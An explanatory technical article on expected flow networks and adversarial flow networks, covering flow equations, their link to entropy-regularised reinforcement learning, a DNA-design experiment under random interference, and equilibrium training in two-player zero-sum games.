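# Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player games

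## Sampling in proportion to reward, and why this is a control problem

Expected flow networks (EFlowNets) are machine-learning models that build an object or play a game one random move at a time, in settings where chance or an opponent decides part of what happens. They extend generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects, such as candidate drug molecules, with probabilities proportional to a score. In GFlowNets, a move had to have the same result every time, so adding a given fragment to a given half-built molecule always had to produce the same larger molecule. In *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2024), Marco Jiralerspong, Bilun Sun, Danilo Vucetic and colleagues set out to lift this restriction because they wanted agents that cope with noisy surroundings and adversaries. EFlowNets keep the equations of an ordinary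 GFlowNet and add one for the moves that the agent does not choose. The paper makes no claim about AI safety. Nikolay Malkin, one of its authors, announced a change of name to Esmeralda S. Whitammer in May 2026 on the web page *Papers and presentations*.

Emmanuel Bengio, Moksh Jain and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), with drug discovery as a motivating case. In that setting, a learner proposes a large batch of candidates in each round and receives a score for each. A learner that only maximises the score tends to fill the batch with near-copies of one high-scoring candidate. Sampling in proportion to the score fills most of the batch with good candidates but still includes some lower-scoring ones.

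Statisticians call this task sampling from an unnormalised distribution. One can compute a positive number R(x) for any object x, but not the total Z of these numbers over all objects, and one wants to draw each x with probability R(x)/Z. If R(x) is a prior probability times a likelihood, the samples come from a Bayesian posterior. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from object to object in a long sequence whose distribution only gradually approaches the right one. A trained GFlowNet needs a single pass per sample. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *GFlowNet Foundations* that this moves the difficulty into training, which would be just as intractable if the high-reward objects shared no structure that a learner could use to guess where others are.

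### Flows on a tree

The possible ways to construct an object form a tree. Each node is a state, or partly built object, and each edge is a move from a state s to one of its children. The root s₀ is the empty object. States without children are finished objects, called terminal states, and each terminal state x has a reward R(x) greater than zero. A policy gives the probability P(s′ | s) of moving from s to its child s′. The probability of ending at x is the product of these probabilities along the path from the root to x.

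A GFlowNet attaches a positive number to each state, the state flow F(s), and asks for three things:

F(x) = R(x) for every terminal state x

F(s) = Σ F(s′), summed over the children s′ of s, for every other state s

P(s′ | s) = F(s′) / F(s)

So F(s) is the total reward reachable from s, and the policy picks each child in proportion to the reward that lies beyond it.

Suppose a tree's root has two branches, where A leads to two leaves with rewards 1 and 3, and B leads to a single leaf with reward 4. The flow of A is 1 + 3 = 4, the flow of B is 4, and the flow of the root is 8. The policy therefore takes each branch with probability 4/8. At A, it takes the leaf with reward 1 with probability 1/4 and the leaf with reward 3 with probability 3/4. The policy thus reaches the three leaves with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, which are their rewards divided by 8. An agent that maximised its reward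 would always choose B.

On any tree, the sampling probabilities are proportional to reward. When the ratios F(s₁)/F(s₀), F(s₂)/F(s₁) and so on are multiplied along a path s₀, s₁, …, x, the intermediate flows cancel, leaving F(x)/F(s₀) = R(x)/Z.

### From equations to a training loss

On a small tree one can compute the flows backwards from the leaves. Useful problems are too big for that: in a molecule-building task that Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) used in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, there are about 10¹⁶ states, each with between 100 and 2,000 possible moves. A neural network has to estimate the flow instead, and training consists of shrinking the amount by which its estimates violate the equations. The usual measure at a state s is the squared log-ratio

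(log F(s) − log Σ F(s′))².

If the network estimates a flow of 6 at the root of the small tree and 4 at each of its two branches, the loss at the root is (log 6 − log 8)², or about 0.083. A root estimate of 600 and a branch total of 800 would give the same loss, because the loss depends on relative error. This matters when flows near the root are many orders of magnitude larger than those near the leaves.

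In one variant, detailed balance, the network learns the policy separately and the loss compares F(s)P(s′ | s) with F(s′) for one move at a time, which avoids the sum over children. Adding the detailed-balance equations over all children gives back the equation with the sum, since the probabilities add to 1. Another variant, trajectory balance, checks a single equation over a complete path. On a tree, Z times the product of the move probabilities must equal R(x). In the example, the path to the leaf worth 3 gives 8 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3. With trajectory balance, a reward at the end of a long path corrects every move on it at once, whereas a one-step loss passes the correction back one state at a time.

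Training can evaluate the loss at states drawn from the current policy, from a store of old samples or from deliberate exploration. Jiralerspong and colleagues count this freedom as a main advantage of GFlowNets. It is possible because the loss at each state is never negative and the true flow makes it zero at all states together. How often training visits a state sets the weight of that state's loss in the total, but if all the weights are positive, the total is zero only when every loss is zero. The visit frequencies therefore do not affect the optimum, provided that training can visit every state and that the network is flexible enough to represent the true flow. If no flow could make every loss zero, the optimum would depend on the weights.

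The optimum does not depend on which states are used for training, but real training stops at a small loss rather than zero, and then the choice of states matters. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the remaining sampling error, measured by the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sampler's output and the target, which is zero only if the two distributions agree. The bound grows with the square root of the loss, so a loss a hundred times smaller makes it ten times tighter. It also grows with the square root of a coverage factor, which compares how often training visits each part of the graph with that part's share of the disagreement between the current flows. If training never visits a place where the flows disagree, the factor is infinite and a small loss does not guarantee accurate sampling.

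### Drawing samples by choosing moves

Turning sampling into a series of choices makes it a control problem, and the branch of control that fits is entropy-regularised (or soft) reinforcement learning. An agent there maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Suppose it stands at a state whose children have values v₁, …, vₙ, and takes child i with probability pᵢ. Its score is

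Σ pᵢvᵢ − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

the expected value plus the entropy of the choice. Rearranged, this equals log Σ exp(vᵢ) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the distribution with probabilities proportional to exp(vᵢ). The best possible score is therefore V(s) = log Σ exp(vᵢ), and the agent gets it by taking child i with probability exp(vᵢ − V(s)).

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of log R(x) at each leaf x and no reward before that. Then exp V(x) = R(x) at the leaves, and at every other state s, exp V(s) is the sum of exp V(s′) over the children s′ of s. These are the flow equations with F = exp V, so the soft agent's value function is log F. Its optimal policy moves from s to s′ with probability F(s′)/F(s), which is also the GFlowNet's policy.

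At branch A, for example, choosing the leaves with probability 1/4 and 3/4 gives an expected log-reward of 0.824 and an entropy of 0.562, which sum to 1.386, or log 4. Always choosing the leaf with reward 3 would give a total of only log 3, or 1.099, because the entropy would be zero.

Tiapkin and colleagues proved a version of this for whole policies. The soft value of any policy at the root is log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of paths it generates and that of the ideal sampler. An agent that always goes to B has a soft value of log 4, while the maximum is log 8. The difference, log 2, is its divergence from the target probabilities of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. Improving at the control problem is therefore the same as getting closer to the target distribution. The derivation also explains why GFlowNet losses use logarithms, which earlier papers had justified only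 on numerical grounds.

### Several paths to one object

For most objects, the graph of states is not a tree. The same fragments can be attached to a molecule in different orders, for example, so several paths lead to one terminal state. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three molecules, where the middle one can be built in two orders and the others in only one. A soft agent whose only reward is log R(x) at the end samples each path to x with probability proportional to R(x). It therefore draws x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths to x. With equal rewards, it draws the middle molecule half the time instead of a third. Because of this bias, GFlowNet researchers believed for some years that the link with soft reinforcement learning held only for trees.

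Tiapkin and colleagues showed that correcting the rewards preserves the link. GFlowNets on general graphs already use a backward policy P_B(s | s′), which divides the flow of each state s′ among its parents s. Detailed balance then reads F(s)P(s′ | s) = F(s′)P_B(s | s′). If the soft agent receives log P_B(s | s′) for every move from s to s′, in addition to log R(x) at the end, its best policy is the GFlowNet's and its value is again log F, on any graph without cycles. In the three-molecule case, a backward policy of 1/2 for each parent of the middle molecule gives its two paths half the weight each, which removes the bias. On a tree, every state has one parent, so P_B is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the correction disappears.

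| GFlowNet | Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| log F of a state | best achievable value from that state |
| log Z | best achievable value at the start |
| log P_B of a move | reward for that move |
| log R of a finished object | reward at the end |

Deleu and colleagues generalised the result by showing that only the sum of the corrections along a path matters, so the corrections can be distributed freely along the path and mixed with rewards earned on the way. They also proved that trajectory balance is, up to a constant factor, the same as an existing soft reinforcement-learning algorithm, path consistency learning. In their test on evolutionary trees for six sets of species, the two methods' correlations between log-probabilities and log-rewards never differed by more than 0.04, which is consistent with this equivalence.

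The correction also explains why proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, did poorly when Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues tried it on this task in 2021. Later papers describe the entropy bonus in that attempt differently (Tiapkin and colleagues report one that was too small, others report none), but they agree that the rewards for single moves were missing. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) uses both an entropy bonus and rewards for single moves. Its version of PPO learned faster than the standard GFlowNet losses on benchmarks that included molecule generation. The equivalence has therefore been useful in practice, but its proof requires a fixed backward policy, and in some of Tiapkin and colleagues' grid experiments a GFlowNet with a learned backward policy did better than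 their soft agent.

In graphs with cycles, flow must also be redefined as the expected number of visits. If it is defined by the probability of a visit, the inflow and outflow of a state no longer match. For example, if a path goes round a loop with probability 1/2 at each opportunity, the chance that it uses the loop at all is 1/2, but the expected number of times round is 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the theory on expected visits and proved that log F remains the soft value. Cycles also create the risk that paths wander indefinitely. In the paper's experiments on a four-dimensional grid, with a learned backward policy and the usual log-ratio losses, paths grew without limit when there was no penalty on total flow. A stronger penalty gave shorter paths but less accurate samples.

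Jiralerspong and colleagues instead turn the graph into a tree by making the history of moves part of each state. Two orders of building the same molecule then count as two different leaves, each with the full reward R(x). An object with n(x) paths leading to it thus gets a total reward of n(x)R(x), the same weighting that the correction removes. Whether this is a defect depends on the task. It does no harm if all objects have the same number of paths, since the common factor cancels, and sequences that grow only at the right-hand end already form a tree. For games, they suggest that this weighting may be desirable, because the path to a position can matter as much as the outcome.

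The best policy in the converted tree still ignores the history, but real networks may benefit from using it. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) constructs a case in which a common type of graph network cannot tell two possible moves apart, so it gives the two resulting objects equal probability whatever their rewards. A network with a memory of the path matched every target tested in the paper. Here the history compensates for a network that fails the flexibility condition, and the rewards do not change.

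All these results assume that each move has a certain outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial by Sergey Levine, equates soft reinforcement learning with exact inference only when the dynamics are deterministic. When they are random, it equates soft reinforcement learning with variational inference, a family of approximations. Deleu and colleagues saw no consensus on how to guarantee a correct sampler when there are both random outcomes and multiple paths. They noted that EFlowNets guarantee that an optimal policy exists with random outcomes, but only on trees.

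## When chance decides part of the outcome: expected flow networks and the DNA design test

Suppose an agent chooses once between two moves. Move a leads to a reward of 9 or a reward of 1, each with probability 1/2, and move b always leads to a reward of 5. To sample in proportion to reward, the agent would have to reach these three outcomes with probabilities 9/15, 1/15 and 5/15. No policy can do this, because the reward of 9 would have to be nine times as likely as the reward of 1, and the two are equally likely however often the agent chooses a.

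Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks*, kept proportional sampling as the goal. Their stochastic GFlowNets split every step in two. The agent's move leads to an intermediate state, and a chance event then leads from there to the next state. The usual detailed-balance equations apply to both halves, but in the second half the environment sets the probabilities and the agent cannot adjust them. In the example, the flow of the intermediate state after move a has to satisfy

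F(a) × 1/2 = 9 and F(a) × 1/2 = 1,

so F(a) would have to be 18 and 2 at once.

No flow satisfies both equations, so training can only minimize the average loss. If the two outcomes appear equally often, the squared log-ratio loss is smallest at F(a) = 6, the geometric mean of 18 and 2, and the agent chooses a with probability 6/11. If the outcome with reward 9 were replayed three times as often as the one with reward 1, F(a) would be about 10.4 and the probability about 0.68. The optimum therefore depends on the training data, which removes the main advantage of GFlowNet losses.

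Stochastic GFlowNets sample in proportion to reward whenever their equations have a solution, and they can be useful even when no solution exists. Pan and colleagues tested them on designing antimicrobial peptides of up to 60 amino acids, with a 10% chance at each step that a random move replaced the chosen one. Averaged over three runs, the stochastic GFlowNet found 19.5 distinct high-reward peptides, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary GFlowNet and 4.3 for soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularised reinforcement-learning algorithm.

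### Expected detailed balance

Jiralerspong and colleagues set three requirements for a better extension of GFlowNets to stochastic environments, and a fourth for games. The extension should reduce to an ordinary GFlowNet when there is no randomness. A sufficiently flexible network should be able to bring every loss to zero at the same time. There should be only one solution on a tree. Stochastic GFlowNets meet only the first requirement.

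An EFlowNet divides the non-terminal states of a tree into agent states, where the agent chooses the next state, and environment states, where chance does. At an environment state s, the next state is s′ with probability P_env(s′ | s). The expected detailed balance equations are:

F(s)P(s′ | s) = F(s′) for every agent state s and each of its children s′

F(s) = Σ P_env(s′ | s)F(s′), summed over the children s′, for every environment state s

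F(x) = R(x) for every terminal state x

The first and third equations are the same as for a GFlowNet on a tree. The second replaces the sum over children with an average. In the example, F(a) = 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 1 = 5 and F(b) = 5, so the root has a flow of 10 and the agent chooses each move with probability 1/2.

Exactly one flow and one policy satisfy these equations (Proposition 1 in the paper), and the proof works backwards from the leaves. The rewards fix the flow of every terminal state. The flow of any other state is the sum or average of its children's flows, so it is uniquely determined once those are known. Sums and averages of positive numbers are positive, so the policy F(s′)/F(s) is always well defined. If there are no environment states, the second equation never applies and the rest is ordinary detailed balance.

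However, outcomes no longer appear in proportion to their rewards. The agent in the example reaches the 9 with probability 1/4, the 1 with probability 1/4 and the 5 with probability 1/2. It still chooses each move with probability proportional to the expected total reward available after that move. The root flow weights each reward by the probability that the chance events on the way to it turn out as needed, which gives 9 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 + 5 = 10, while the unweighted sum of the rewards is 15.

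### An average over possible worlds

Proposition 5 gives this policy a second interpretation. Suppose we draw the outcome of every chance event in advance, according to its probability, leaving a tree in which only the agent chooses. An ordinary GFlowNet has a well-defined flow on each such tree. The EFlowNet's policy is proportional to the average of these flows over all the ways the chance events could turn out.

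The example has two possible worlds. Move a leads to 9 in the first and to 1 in the second, so its flow is 9 in one and 1 in the other, while the flow of b is 5 in both. The average flow is 5 for both moves, which again gives each a probability of 1/2. Averaging the policies instead of the flows would give a probability of about 0.40 for a, because the GFlowNet policies for the two worlds choose it with probability 9/14 and 1/6.

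The proof shows that the averaged flows obey the EFlowNet equations. They do at an agent state because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An environment state has only one child in each world, and grouping the worlds by that child gives an average weighted by P_env. Since the equations have only one solution, the averaged flows must be the EFlowNet's.

### Averaging rewards or their logarithms

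On a deterministic tree, log F is the value function of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, but this equivalence fails when the tree includes chance events. At a chance event, a soft agent with a reward of log R at the leaves averages logarithms, so it values move a at 1/2 × log 9 + 1/2 × log 1 = log 3. It treats the move like a guaranteed reward of 3, the geometric mean of 9 and 1, and chooses it with probability 3/8, whereas the EFlowNet chooses it with probability 1/2. The EFlowNet uses the ordinary mean, which is never smaller than the geometric mean, so a soft agent never values a gamble more highly than the EFlowNet does.

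This difference also affects training. When a chance event has many possible outcomes, computing the average in the second equation is expensive, and it is tempting to draw one outcome s′ and shrink the squared difference between log F(s) and log F(s′). The value that minimises the average of such squares is the mean of the logarithms, so F(a) would end up at 3 instead of 5. Jiralerspong and colleagues avoid the sum in another way. They train an additional distribution Q over the outcomes of each chance event and require

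F(s)Q(s′ | s) = F(s′)P_env(s′ | s)

for each outcome separately. The probabilities in Q add up to 1 exactly when F(s) is the correct average. In the example, Q gives the 9 a probability of 9 × 0.5/5 = 0.9 and the 1 a probability of 0.1. With these values both equations hold, so single outcomes are enough for training.

Q reweights the distribution of chance events by success, giving more weight to an outcome the more reward lies beyond it. The same reweighting appears in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, where Levine treats the reward as the log-probability of an imaginary event called "optimality" and asks which moves are likely given that this event occurs. Exact inference gives a chance event the value log E[exp V], which is the EFlowNet's average with F = exp V. It also conditions the chance events on optimality, which produces Q. EFlowNets therefore perform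 the exact inference, while standard soft reinforcement learning performs the variational approximation. This link is derived here from the two sets of equations and does not appear in the EFlowNet paper.

Levine regards the exact answer as a poor guide to action. One outcome with a very high value can dominate the average even if other outcomes are likely and terrible, so the agent seeks out risk. This happens because the derivation gives the agent partial control over chance, with a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the dynamics it assumes and the real ones. In the example, the expected log-reward under Q is 1.977 and the divergence of Q from a fair coin is 0.368, which leaves 1.609, or log 5. Levine proposes holding the dynamics fixed, which lowers the value to log 3.

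Whether an EFlowNet seeks risk depends on how its designer turned a score into a reward. It is indifferent to risk in the reward R because it averages R over the chance outcomes. Designers often set R = f^β, where f is the score and a larger β makes the sampler favour high scores more strongly. Suppose one move leads to a score of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and another always leads to 0.6. At β = 1, the gamble has a flow of 0.5, less than the sure move's 0.6. At β = 4, the gamble has a flow of 0.328, about 2.5 times the sure move's 0.6⁴, or 0.130. The preference switches at a β of roughly 1.6. A larger β has the opposite effect on the soft agent, strengthening its preference for the sure move, because it uses the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.3, and so values the gamble at 0.3^β and the sure move at 0.6^β.

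| β | Probability of the gamble, EFlowNet | Probability of the gamble, soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

β controls how sharply the sampler prefers good objects and, when chance affects the outcome, how strongly it favors risky choices. A laboratory that makes hundreds of candidates and keeps the best few may want to take risks, but an agent with only one attempt would have reason to avoid them.

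### Writing DNA under random interference

The experiment in the EFlowNet paper uses a task from Pan and colleagues, who noted that real synthesis can also yield variants of the ordered protein. The agent writes an eight-letter DNA sequence from left to right from an alphabet of four, giving 65,536 possible sequences. After each move, the environment replaces the new letter with a uniformly random one with probability α. The reward is f^β, where f is a model's estimate of how strongly the sequence binds to a target protein. At α = 0.5, the highest value Pan and colleagues used for this task, an intended letter appears with probability 0.625, and all eight appear as intended only 2.3% of the time.

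Jiralerspong and colleagues compared EFlowNets with stochastic GFlowNets, an ordinary GFlowNet that ignores the interference, and soft actor-critic. They trained each method with five random seeds at several values of α and β. They then drew 2,048 sequences from each trained model and measured the mean reward of the best 100 and the number of distinct modes, which are high-reward sequences that differ sufficiently from one another.

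EFlowNets did best on both measures when β was large, and tended to find more diverse high-reward sequences, especially when α was also high. That claim does not cover smaller values of β, where rewards are flatter and stochastic GFlowNets had looked strongest. Pan and colleagues had used only β = 3. The new comparison also weakened their result, because soft actor-critic often beat the stochastic GFlowNet. Jiralerspong and colleagues wrote their own version of soft actor-critic for this comparison because the original code was not available.

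The paper attributes the pattern to the stochastic GFlowNet's equations having no solution, and the arithmetic of the task supports this explanation. At α = 0.5, every letter appears with a probability between 0.125 and 0.625, whatever the agent does. Suppose one possible last letter gives a score of 0.9 and the other three give 0.5. At β = 1, the best letter has 37.5% of the total reward, which is within that range. At β = 3, it has 66%, which is above the 62.5% limit, so the equations have no solution.

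The EFlowNet's own optimum in this task can also be worked out, although the paper does not do so. Let p be the share of the reward still reachable from a partial sequence that lies beyond a given next letter. The interference affects all letters alike: summed over the agent's four moves, the probabilities of getting that letter add up to 1. The flow of a partial sequence is therefore the total reward of its completions, exactly as it would be without interference. The policy picks the letter with probability

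(1 − α)p + α/4.

This mixes the noise-free policy with random letters in the same proportion as the environment, which then adds its own noise. At α = 0.5, the agent chooses a letter with nearly all the reward only 62.5% of the time, and that letter appears 44% of the time. If this held at all eight positions, a batch of 2,048 would contain about 3 copies of the best sequence, compared with about 48 for an agent that always chose the best letter.

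A flat policy helps explain why EFlowNets found many modes, but it makes their lead in top-100 reward harder to explain. As β grows, a soft agent with a reward of β log f almost always aims for the best letter, so with perfect training it should score highest on that measure. The reported lead probably reflects how well the networks trained more than their training objective. The test also provides little evidence about attitudes to risk, because no letter is safer than another in the way that b is safer than a, and the top-100 measure ignores 95% of the samples and thus most failures.

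### When the agent has to learn the odds

Proposition 1 takes P_env as given, but in the DNA test, every method that used the transition probabilities had to estimate them with a second network trained on the transitions observed so far. The proposition holds for any set of probabilities, so it still applies to the estimate, but the unique solution is correct for the estimated environment rather than the real one. If the estimated probability of the 9 in the opening example were 0.6, F(a) would be 5.8 and the agent would choose a with probability 0.54.

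The choice of training data matters again, because the estimate will be poor in states that training rarely visits, even if the flow losses there are zero. Errors also compound over a sequence of chance events, because the flow at the root depends on the product of their probabilities along each path. If every estimate is within 10% of the true probability, the flow eight chance events before the end can still be wrong by a factor of about two. The guarantee holds again in the limit where the model has seen enough transitions from every state.

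### When the reward is uncertain

The reward can also be uncertain, because the score f usually comes from a model and a laboratory measurement may disagree with it. Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), a group that includes most of the EFlowNet researchers, study this problem in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, moves have predictable results and only the reward is uncertain. They conclude that sampling in proportion to reward is the wrong goal for finding a few good candidates among very many.

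Their first argument is that many mediocre objects can outweigh an excellent one, because the flow of a state adds up everything beyond it. Suppose a sampler has built the best possible sequence and must decide whether to stop or to add up to five more letters from an alphabet of 20. There are 3.2 million sequences with exactly five more letters. Even if the best sequence has 1,000 times the reward of each of these, the sampler stops with a probability of at most 0.03%. Averaging over the children has the opposite fault, because one excellent object deep in the tree loses weight at every level above it. The paper's method, trajectory general mellowmax, interpolates between a sum and an average that favours the better children.

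The second argument is about robustness. A regularised agent, such as one with an entropy bonus, acts as if it were preparing for the worst changes an adversary could make to its rewards within a certain set. For the entropy bonus, and hence for a GFlowNet on a tree, the set contains all changes r to the log-rewards of the available moves that satisfy Σ exp(−r) ≤ 1. With two or more moves, every r must be positive, so the adversary can only raise the rewards. Proportional sampling therefore doesn't protect against a score that is too optimistic, which is the error that wastes laboratory time. With a plain average over two moves, the condition becomes ½ Σ exp(−r) ≤ 1, and the adversary can lower one log-reward by almost log 2 if it raises the other.

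In tests on three biological design tasks, the new method matched or beat GFlowNets and two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The gap was largest for green fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids, where the best version of the method averaged a score of 2.95 for its top distinct candidates over 15 runs, against 1.90 for a GFlowNet. These scores come from the model rather than a laboratory, so they show better search but do not test the robustness argument. Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues also checked whether a larger β would be a simpler solution. Raising it as far as 8,192 improved the GFlowNet's results on the fluorescent protein, but never to the level of the new method. On the other two tasks, values above 256 made the GFlowNet's results worse.

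## Two samplers playing against each other: equilibrium and training rule

An EFlowNet can treat an opponent's moves as chance events if the opponent's policy is fixed. The problem is harder when the opponent is also learning, because each player's environment then changes whenever the other's policy does.

Jiralerspong and colleagues define an adversarial flow network (AFlowNet) as several EFlowNets that share a game tree. Each unfinished position belongs to the player whose turn it is, everyone sees the whole position, and each player i has its own reward Rᵢ(x) > 0 for every finished game x. Player i's EFlowNet treats the other players' policies as its environment. With two players, the equations at a state s where player 1 moves are:

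F₁(s) = Σ F₁(s′) and P₁(s′ | s) = F₁(s′) / F₁(s)

F₂(s) = Σ P₁(s′ | s)F₂(s′)

Where player 2 moves, the roles are reversed.

In a game with turns, a policy at a position s depends only on the flows of later positions. Suppose player 1 moves at s and both players' flows are known for all the children of s. Player 1's flows there give F₁(s) and P₁, and P₁ then gives F₂(s). Working back from the finished games determines every flow and every policy. By Proposition 2 in the paper, there is therefore exactly one set of mutually consistent policies, for any number of players and any positive rewards, whether or not the players' interests conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, both players choose at the same moment, so each policy depends on the other and one has to search for a mutually consistent pair.

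### Rewards for a win, a draw and a loss

For two-player zero-sum games, the paper starts with a reward R°ᵢ(x) of e^λ for a win, 1 for a draw and e^−λ for a loss. A larger λ spreads these rewards further apart. At λ = 2, they are 7.39, 1 and 0.135.

These rewards can lead to bad play because a player's flow sums over all its later options. Suppose a player can either win at once or make a move that leads, after a forced reply, to a choice among ten drawing moves. At λ = 2, the win has a flow of 7.39 and the other move has a flow of 10, so the player takes the win only 42% of the time. Jiralerspong and colleagues saw agents in complex games pass up immediate wins for moves with many continuations. With a larger λ, it takes more draws to outweigh a win, but this can still happen. At λ = 10, a win has a flow of about 22,000, but five further turns with ten options each lead to 100,000 draws,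 with a total flow of 100,000.

Their remedy is the branch-adjusted reward

Rᵢ(x) = R°ᵢ(x) / Bᵢ(x),

where Bᵢ(x) is the number of moves open to player i at each of its turns, multiplied together. In the example, the player has two options now, so the immediate win is worth 7.39/2 = 3.69. Each draw is worth 1/(2 × 10), and the ten draws together are worth 0.5. The player now takes the win 88% of the time. The adjustment in effect replaces the sum over a player's own later moves with an average, so a delayed win counts as much as an immediate one only if every later choice also wins.

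### How one player's flow determines the other's

Proposition 3 concerns the product of the two players' flows. It states that F₁(s)F₂(s) is the flow of an ordinary GFlowNet with reward R₁(x)R₂(x). Where player 1 moves,

F₁(s)F₂(s) = F₁(s) Σ P₁(s′ | s)F₂(s′) = Σ F₁(s′)F₂(s′),

because F₁(s)P₁(s′ | s) = F₁(s′). The same argument works with the roles reversed.

In a zero-sum game, R°₁(x)R°₂(x) = 1 for every outcome, so the product of the adjusted rewards is 1/(B₁(x)B₂(x)). This is the probability that two players who choose their moves uniformly at random would reach x. The probabilities of random play also satisfy the flow equations, since the chance of reaching a position is the sum of the chances of reaching its children. A tree has only one flow for given rewards, so the two must agree at every position:

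F₁(s)F₂(s) = 1 / (B₁(s)B₂(s)),

where Bᵢ(s) counts only the moves up to s. Once we know player 1's flow, we therefore know player 2's.

This makes it possible to calculate the equilibrium with a single number per position. Let G(s) = B₁(s)F₁(s), which is e^λ, 1 or e^−λ at the end of the game, depending on player 1's result. Earlier positions follow two rules:

- Where player 1 moves, G(s) is the arithmetic mean of its children's values.
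- Where player 2 moves, G(s) is their harmonic mean, which is the number of children divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their values.

These rules do not appear together in the paper, but they follow from its propositions. The first rule holds because F₁ is a sum over the n children and B₁ is n times larger at each child than at s, so the sum becomes an average. The second holds because player 2 picks each child s′ in proportion to F₂(s′), which is proportional to 1/G(s′) by the product formula. Averaging G(s′) with those weights gives the harmonic mean.

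Consider a game at λ = 2 in which each side moves once. If player 1 chooses move *a*, player 2 chooses between a win for player 1 and a win for itself. If player 1 chooses *b*, player 2 chooses between two draws. The value of *a* is the harmonic mean of 7.39 (a win for player 1) and 0.135 (a loss), which is 0.266. The value of *b* is 1. Player 1 picks moves in proportion to these values, so it plays *a* 21% of the time. After *a*, player 2 picks its own win 98% of the time. The value at the start is the arithmetic mean of 0.266 and 1, or 0.633.

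### Trajectory balance for games

Trajectory balance, which checks one equation over a whole path, does not appear to carry over to EFlowNets in general, according to Jiralerspong and colleagues. In a zero-sum game it does, because the opponent's policy also reveals how player 1's flow changes. If n moves are available at s, the two rules for G give

nP₁(s′ | s) = G(s′) / G(s) where player 1 moves,

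nP₂(s′ | s) = G(s) / G(s′) where player 2 moves.

Dividing the product of the first ratios by the product of the second cancels every intermediate value and leaves G(x)/G(s₀). Write Z for G(s₀), the value at the start, and Π for a product over one player's moves in the game. Since G(x) = R°₁(x) = B₁(x)R₁(x), the result is Proposition 4:

Z × Π P₁ = R₁(x) × B₂(x) × Π P₂.

In the small game, each player always has two options, so the branching factors cancel and Z should equal R°₁ × P₂/P₁ on every path.

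| Path | R°₁ | P₁ | P₂ | R°₁ × P₂/P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then player 2 wins | 0.135 | 0.210 | 0.982 | 0.633 |
| a, then player 1 wins | 7.389 | 0.210 | 0.018 | 0.633 |
| b, then either draw | 1 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.633 |

Conversely, any policies that satisfy the equation on every path for some constant Z are the equilibrium policies. The proof starts from a position s whose children are all finished games. If player 1 moves at s, only P₁(x | s) and R₁(x) differ between the children's equations, so P₁(x | s) must be proportional to R₁(x). Adding these equations gives the equation for a smaller game that ends at s. Repeating this step works back to the start of the game. If player 2 moves at s, its probabilities must be proportional to 1/R₁(x), and hence to its own reward.

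The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the equation. Computing it requires only the two policies and the number log Z, not estimates of the flows. If both policies start uniform and Z starts at 1, the training loss is zero for a drawn game and λ² for a decisive one. After a win for player 1, a gradient step makes player 1's moves more likely and player 2's less likely, and raises Z. After a win for player 2, it does the reverse. The updates stop when the two sides are equal, so the probability of a winning move does not keep rising to 1.

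The trajectory balance loss also avoids a familiar difficulty of self-play. Simple gradient methods, in which one player raises a score and the other lowers it, can cycle or diverge, as Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022). With trajectory balance, both players' updates reduce the same squared error, although a neural network can still get stuck before the error reaches zero.

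Jiralerspong and colleagues train their agents in a loop:

1. The two policies play a batch of games against each other. A temperature of 1.5 flattens their move probabilities, so that they explore more.
2. The complete games go into a replay buffer, a store that discards its oldest games when it is full.
3. The program draws random batches from the buffer and adjusts the network and log Z to reduce the loss.

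Each round adds 10,240 games. The buffer holds that many for tic-tac-toe and 250,000 for Connect-4, so a Connect-4 agent also learns from games played by much older versions of itself. Training on old games is valid because, as with other GFlowNet losses, the optimum does not depend on which version of the agent played them.

An AFlowNet chooses a move with one pass through its network. AlphaZero, the game-playing system that the paper uses for comparison, runs a tree search before each move of self-play. In these experiments, each search uses 25 simulations, with a network pass for each. AFlowNets can therefore generate more games with the same computing power, but a loss over a complete game needs more memory, and its gradients become noisier as games get longer. In tournaments, the trained agent always plays its most probable move instead of sampling.

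### Why play approaches minimax

In minimax, the standard account of perfect play in a zero-sum game, one player takes the maximum of the values available to it and the other takes the minimum. The rules for G soften this by replacing the maximum with an arithmetic mean and the minimum with a harmonic mean. For n positive numbers, the arithmetic mean lies between the maximum and one nth of it, while the harmonic mean lies between the minimum and n times it.

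On the scale (log G)/λ, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Replacing a maximum or minimum with a mean changes a value by at most (log n)/λ on this scale. These errors can add up over the rest of the game, but in any finite game they shrink to zero as λ grows, so the values approach those of minimax. This argument and the bounds below are derived from the paper's propositions but do not appear in the paper.

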